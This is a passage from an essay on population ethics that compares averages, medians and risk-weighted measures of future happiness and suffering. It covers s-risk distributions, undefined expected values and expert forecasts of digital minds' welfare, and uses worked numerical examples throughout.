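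These views also don't make every future with some extreme suffering equally urgent. Someone who believes that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering still has reason to keep the number of victims as low as possible. If the suffering is equally severe in three possible futures, but people can lower the probability of only two of them, those two are more urgent.

| Possible future | Share in extreme suffering | Number in extreme suffering | Achievable cut in probability | Expected number spared |
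|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁵ minds | 1 in 10¹⁰ | 10²⁵ | None | 0 |
| 10²² minds | 1% | 10²⁰ | 1 percentage point | 10¹⁸ |
| 10¹⁶ minds | 90% | 9 × 10¹⁵ | 1 percentage point | 9 × 10¹³ |

A negative utilitarian would judge all three futures bad on balance, as would anyone who thinks happiness cannot make up for suffering beyond a threshold that these futures exceed. But efforts should go first to the future with 10²² minds, even though 99% of them may be happy. The future with 10³⁵ minds has the most victims, but working on it would achieve nothing unless someone finds a way to make it less likely. Omelas, with its one suffering child, would be a far lower priority than any of these futures that people could prevent.

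Not every suffering-focused principle counts victims this way. Knutsson describes the philosopher Joseph Mendola's proposal that people should improve the worst-off moment of experience in the world. If that were the only aim, one extremely bad moment would take priority over any number of slightly better ones.

On lexical views, the majority's happiness may still matter, but only when options are equal in extreme suffering. Ties would be rare, because almost any choice could slightly change the chance that someone suffers terribly. On a strict lexical view, happiness would therefore almost never decide anything, even the choice between two pleasant ways to spend an afternoon. People who find that absurd could ignore probabilities below some threshold, but they would need to say what the threshold is, and tiny probabilities can matter a great deal when a future might contain 10²⁵ victims.

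## Average and median across possible futures

People can also take averages and medians over possible futures instead of over minds, weighting each future by its probability. The median future has about half the probability on either side. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks that expected happiness exceeds expected suffering, plausibly by a lot. But it adds in a footnote that the median future is less likely to be positive, because most of the expected happiness comes from a few unlikely scenarios with vast amounts of it.

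Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures. Two are worth +1,000,000 each, 38 are worth +1 each and 60 are worth −1 each. The average is about +20,000, but the median is −1. If the good futures contain only happiness and the bad ones only suffering, expected happiness is about 33,000 times expected suffering, even though there is a 60% chance that the future will be bad on balance.

The median future can be good even when the average is very bad. If 98 of 100 equally likely futures are worth +1 and the other two are worth −1,000,000, the median is +1 and the average is about −20,000. In this example, someone who says things will probably go well and someone who says the future is terrible in expectation could agree about every probability.

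Only one future will happen, and in the first example it can't be worth anything close to +20,000. The average still matters, mainly because it takes the stakes into account. If two of 100 futures are disasters, a policy that cuts the chance of disaster from 2% to 1% raises the average by about 10,000 but leaves the median at +1. As with minds, the median can also exaggerate small changes near the middle of the ranking.

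Someone who doesn't want two futures in a hundred to determine the result could give extra weight to bad outcomes instead of using the median. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* discusses a theory of this kind, risk-weighted expected utility. The philosopher Lara Buchak interprets risk aversion as the judgment that improving the worst outcome matters more than improving the best one.

A simple version starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of the chance of getting it. In the first example, the worst outcome is −1. There is a 40% chance of doing at least two units better and a 2% chance of a further 999,999 units. The squares of these chances are 0.16 and 0.0004, so the total is about +399 instead of +20,000. With the fourth power instead of the square, the total is about −0.8. So a moderately risk-averse person would still welcome this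 set of futures, but a very risk-averse person wouldn't.

### Why the best futures might be rare

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest thinking of the future's value as the product of many factors. Their candidates include how society treats digital beings, which theory of wellbeing it acts on and how it divides resources in space. Suppose there are four independent factors, each equally likely to be 1 or 0.1. The best future is worth 1, the average is about 0.09 and the median is 0.01. The best future, in which all four factors are 1, has only a one in 16 chance of happening, but it contributes about two thirds of the average.

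*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that multiplying factors between zero and one can never produce a negative value, although futures worse than nothing are easy to imagine. We can allow for such futures by adding suffering worth −0.05 to every future in the example. The average is then still about +0.04, but the median is −0.04.

Great futures are rare among all conceivable ones, but that doesn't make them improbable, because people may aim for them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) makes this point with aeroplanes. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that can fly, but flight is common because engineers designed for it.

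Aiming for a good future is harder when people want different things. In *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*, Althaus thinks there are probably many more futures that nearly everyone would consider extremely bad than futures that nearly everyone would consider extremely good. If so, a future that looks excellent to the people who bring it about may look mediocre or worse to many others.

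### The expected share can point the wrong way

Averaging the share of sufferers over possible futures causes a different problem, because it ignores each future's population. Suppose there is a 99% chance of a small future and a 1% chance of a very large one.

| | Small future | Large future |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 99% | 1% |
| Minds | 10¹² | 10²⁰ |
| Share of sufferers | 10% | 0.1% |
| Sufferers if it happens | 10¹¹ | 10¹⁷ |
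| Contribution to the expected share | 9.9 percentage points | 0.001 percentage points |
| Contribution to the expected number of sufferers | about 10¹¹ | 10¹⁵ |

The expected share of sufferers is about 9.9%, and nearly all of that comes from the small future. But about 99.99% of expected sufferers are in the large future, where the share is a hundred times lower.

Halving the share in the small future would cut the expected share to about 5% and spare roughly 5 × 10¹⁰ minds in expectation. Halving it in the large future would barely change the expected share but would spare 5 × 10¹⁴ minds, about ten thousand times as many. Someone who wanted fewer sufferers would therefore choose the wrong project if they compared the two by expected share.

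Dividing the expected number of sufferers by the expected number of minds instead gives about 0.1%. This calculation gives the large future more weight because it has more minds. Both calculations are correct, but a forecast that "10% of future minds will suffer" could be based on either one, and here their results differ by a factor of 100.

### Estimates of the ratio of happiness to suffering

Forecasts of the ratio of happiness to suffering need the same care. To find out whether the future is good in expectation, one has to divide expected happiness by expected suffering. Averaging the ratios from each possible future doesn't answer that question, and it can't be done if any of those futures contains no suffering.

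| Whose estimate | Happiness per unit of suffering | Assumed exchange rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed effective altruists, reported in an essay of 2016 | 1,000,000 | Extreme happiness is about as good as extreme suffering is bad |
| Center on Long-Term Risk, in the same essay | More than 1, plausibly quite a bit more | The same |
| Tomasik, in an online discussion | 2 to 50 | A minute of medieval torture is worth accepting for a few days or weeks of good life |

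The Center on Long-Term Risk rejects the first figure mainly because forecasts of the distant future could be wrong in ways that nobody has thought of. If there is a one in 1,000 chance of a future with as much suffering as the best possible future has happiness, the ratio can't be higher than about 1,000. Someone who defends a ratio of a million has to be practically certain that no such future will happen.

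The center also argues that people underestimate the combined probability of many unlikely scenarios. If there were 20 independent ways for astronomical suffering to come about, each with a 2% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 33%. The center concedes that many of the same processes could produce happiness by accident, but it thinks people would strongly disvalue more arrangements of matter than they would strongly value.

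There is also a good reason to expect a ratio above 1. Gloor, who co-wrote the essay, has written elsewhere that extremely good outcomes seem a lot more likely than extremely bad ones, because a future civilisation would want to bring about the good ones, while the bad ones would require things to go wrong in very specific ways. He thinks moderately good and moderately bad outcomes are about equally likely, or at least that this view is defensible.

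Tomasik's range already includes an exchange rate, so it isn't directly comparable with the other estimates. He thought a factor of 2 to 50 was reasonable using ordinary people's trade-offs, which he called "insane". Using his own trade-offs, he thought the future was almost certain to be negative in expectation.

Suppose, for example, that all future suffering is like medieval torture and that ordinary people would accept a minute of it in exchange for a week of good life. If the ratio at that rate is 50, anyone who wants more than 50 weeks of good life for each minute of torture should consider the future bad in expectation. If the ratio is 2, so should anyone who wants more than two weeks.

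### What experts expect for digital minds

Any such ratio could depend heavily on digital minds. *Digital Minds*, an overview of research questions about them, cites the argument that they could vastly outnumber humans in a relatively short time. Because electronic hardware is so fast, a digital mind might also fit many lifetimes of experience into a few hours.

In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in early 2025, including digital minds researchers, AI researchers, philosophers and professional forecasters. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked participants to consider only those whose capacity for welfare was roughly equal to a human's or greater. For the question on net welfare, participants assumed that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. They then rated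 the combined welfare of all digital minds ten years later from 1 (strongly negative) through 4 (roughly neutral) to 7 (strongly positive).

Among the 52 people who answered, the median was 5 and the mean was 4.4. About 20% expected net welfare to be negative. Optimists suggested that developers might design digital minds to be happy, that happy minds might be more productive or easier to sell, and that digital minds might be able to change their own unpleasant states. Pessimists mentioned exploitation, a lack of legal protection and possible intense suffering during training.

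This modestly supports optimism, but the median and mean are taken across experts' answers, not across possible futures. The 20% isn't the probability that welfare will be negative. The question asked about welfare "in expectation", so an expert could answer 5 while believing that a bad outcome was more likely than not, as in the first example with 100 futures.

The scale also doesn't measure how large the effects are. A "strongly positive" answer could mean that happiness exceeds suffering tenfold or a millionfold, so nobody can turn these answers into a ratio like Tomasik's. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who consider digital minds especially likely or important.

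The survey covers only the first decade, but its median estimates suggest that digital minds could have as much total capacity for welfare as a billion humans within five years of the first one. Participants also expected the public to significantly underestimate that capacity.

### Do the worst futures contain most of the suffering?

Someone who wants to reduce suffering needs to know how unevenly it is spread across possible futures. In *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?*, Baumann (2021) suggests several ways to measure this. One is to check whether the worst 1% of futures account for more than half of expected suffering, or the worst 5% for more than 80%. Another is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if every future contains the same amount of suffering and close to 1 if nearly all of it is in a few futures. Baumann suggests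 0.75 as a possible cut-off above which extreme outcomes would dominate.

He finds it plausible that future suffering depends on many independent factors multiplied together, such as how much people cooperate and which values they hold. This leads to a lognormal distribution, meaning the logarithm of suffering follows a bell curve. How widely futures differ depends on σ, the standard deviation of that curve. When σ is 1, a future one standard deviation worse than the median contains 2.7 times as much suffering as the median. When σ is 3, it contains 20 times as much.

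| σ | Average suffering ÷ median suffering | Suffering in the worst 1% of futures | Suffering in the worst 5% of futures | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 9% | 26% | 0.52 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 37% | 64% | 0.84 |
| 3 | 90 | 75% | 91% | 0.97 |

The tests give different results when σ is 2. The Gini coefficient is well above 0.75, but the worst 1% of futures contain far less than half of the suffering.

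Baumann doubts that the expected suffering in different plausible states of the world varies by more than about six orders of magnitude. How wide a spread this allows depends on how much of the probability the range is meant to cover. If it covers the middle 95%, σ is about 3.5 and the worst 1% of futures contain almost 90% of expected suffering. If it covers 99.99%, σ is about 1.8 and the worst 1% contain about 29%. People who accept his six orders of magnitude could therefore still disagree about whether the worst futures contain most of the expected suffering.

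He also distinguishes two kinds of spread. The first is in the total amount of suffering, which may vary enormously just because nobody knows how large the universe is or whether this world is a simulation. That uncertainty makes the distribution very unequal but doesn't help people decide which future to prevent. He therefore prefers the second, which compares states of the world that people might influence by the suffering expected from each, given present knowledge. He concludes that people should devote a significant fraction of their resources to worst cases and the rest to other outcomes.

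The Center for Reducing Suffering's *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks* adds that the worst 1% of futures needn't resemble each other. In a standard collection of American English texts, only 0.27% of the different words account for half of all the words used, but that is still 135 words. If half of expected suffering likewise came from 135 different sources, someone who worked on only two or three would miss most of it.

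A broad approach could also achieve more by making people more willing to prevent many kinds of suffering, and it is safer if current guesses about the worst sources are wrong. These are good reasons to avoid focusing on only one scenario, but they don't show that the median future deserves as much attention as the bad ones.

### When the average doesn't exist

All these comparisons assume that expected values exist. In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, Wilkinson (2026) argues that the expected value of humanity's future may be undefined, even if no possible future has infinite value.

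One of his examples is the Pasadena game, which has a 1/2 chance of a value of +2, a 1/4 chance of −2, a 1/8 chance of +8/3 and so on forever, with alternating signs. Multiplying each value by its probability gives the terms 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on. Added in that order, they total about 0.69. If each positive term is followed by two negative ones, they total about 0.35, and other orders can give any total. Since no order is the correct one, the game has no expected value.

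In another example, the Agnesi game, the possible values form a symmetrical hump around zero with very thick tails. Values between 100 and 1,000 are about a tenth as likely as values between 10 and 100 but ten times as large, so both ranges add about the same amount to the average. Each further tenfold range adds that amount again, so the positive side adds up to infinity and the negative side to minus infinity. The game therefore has no average, although its median is zero.

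Wilkinson thinks something similar is plausible for the real future, because there is some chance that humanity survives into a period about which we can predict almost nothing from present evidence. If he is right, someone who compared options only by expected total value could never say that one was better than another. Even adding one unit of value to every possible future wouldn't count as an improvement.

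It would be an improvement by the median, but the median still wouldn't reflect the size of rare disasters. Wilkinson instead favours a stronger extension of expected value theory that can compare such options, though he finds that many existing proposals fail. Sensitivity to risk could also help. Rejecting the idea that value adds up without limit could help too, because the average always exists if every future's value lies between fixed limits.

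### Which futures to work on

Assuming expected values exist, Althaus compares the expected ratio of happiness to suffering with a person's exchange rate. The reason to prevent extinction gets stronger as the ratio rises above the exchange rate, and the reason to prevent s-risks or otherwise improve the future's quality gets stronger as the ratio falls below it. In the first example with 100 futures, the turning point is an exchange rate of about 33,000, even though most of the futures are bad.

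Gloor calls a moral view "downside-focused" if, given the facts, it mainly recommends making bad outcomes less likely. An "upside-focused" view puts more weight on bringing about very good outcomes. A classical utilitarian could hold either kind of view. Gloor thinks classical utilitarians are right to be optimistic, but they would become downside-focused if they had good reason to expect a terrible future and little hope of a happy one.

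Gloor's rough guess is that a view counts as downside-focused if it treats preventing extreme suffering as 100 or perhaps 1,000 times as important as creating the best possible happiness. Most of the average answers in the surveys by Caviola and colleagues implied rates below 5, so if he is right, the typical participant would be upside-focused. The median of 100 in their pilot study on creating a new world would be borderline.

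To show what a downside-focused view recommends, Gloor imagines a 10% chance that life on Earth continues much as it is now and a 10% chance that space colonisation leads to astronomical suffering. Suppose the first future contains one unit of suffering and the second contains a billion. Turning the first into a paradise would prevent 0.1 units of suffering in expectation, while cutting the chance of the second from 10% to 9% would prevent 10 million units.

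Daniel's warning about risks that nobody can do anything about applies here too. Baumann points out that some futures may contain so much suffering because it is hard to prevent there. The Center on Long-Term Risk is more hopeful. It thinks that steering away from whole classes of bad outcomes might be easier than reaching the narrow range of outcomes with vast happiness and no vast suffering.

People often argue that we should prevent extinction first because wiser descendants could decide later whether reducing suffering should take priority. Gloor thinks this argument has some force but that people often overrate it. If careful and compassionate people end up in control, we will already have avoided most of the worst futures. Much of the expected suffering is in futures where such people never gain control. He still thinks people with downside-focused views shouldn't increase the risk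 of extinction, and should cooperate with those who want humanity to have a long future.

People with upside-focused views may also have reason to work on the future's quality. Moorhouse and MacAskill treat the future's expected value as the probability that humanity survives multiplied by the expected value of the future if it does. If the probability of survival is 80% and the expected value given survival is 10% of the best achievable, the product is 0.08. Making survival certain would raise it to 0.10, while raising the expected value given survival to 20% would raise it to 0.16. This comparison doesn't account for how hard each change would be to achieve.

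Upside-focused and downside-focused views differ most about futures where a small minority suffers. Gloor describes a "flawed paradise" in which 99% of a vast population flourishes and 1% lives in constant misery. He counts it as an s-risk, although upside-focused views would rank it close to a perfect paradise. A weakly downside-focused view might rank it near today's world, and a strongly downside-focused view would rank it much lower.

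If a future contains both misery and flourishing, nearly everyone could support a targeted solution that removes the misery and keeps the flourishing, but only a few views would favour preventing that future altogether. How people try to prevent the suffering therefore matters a great deal.
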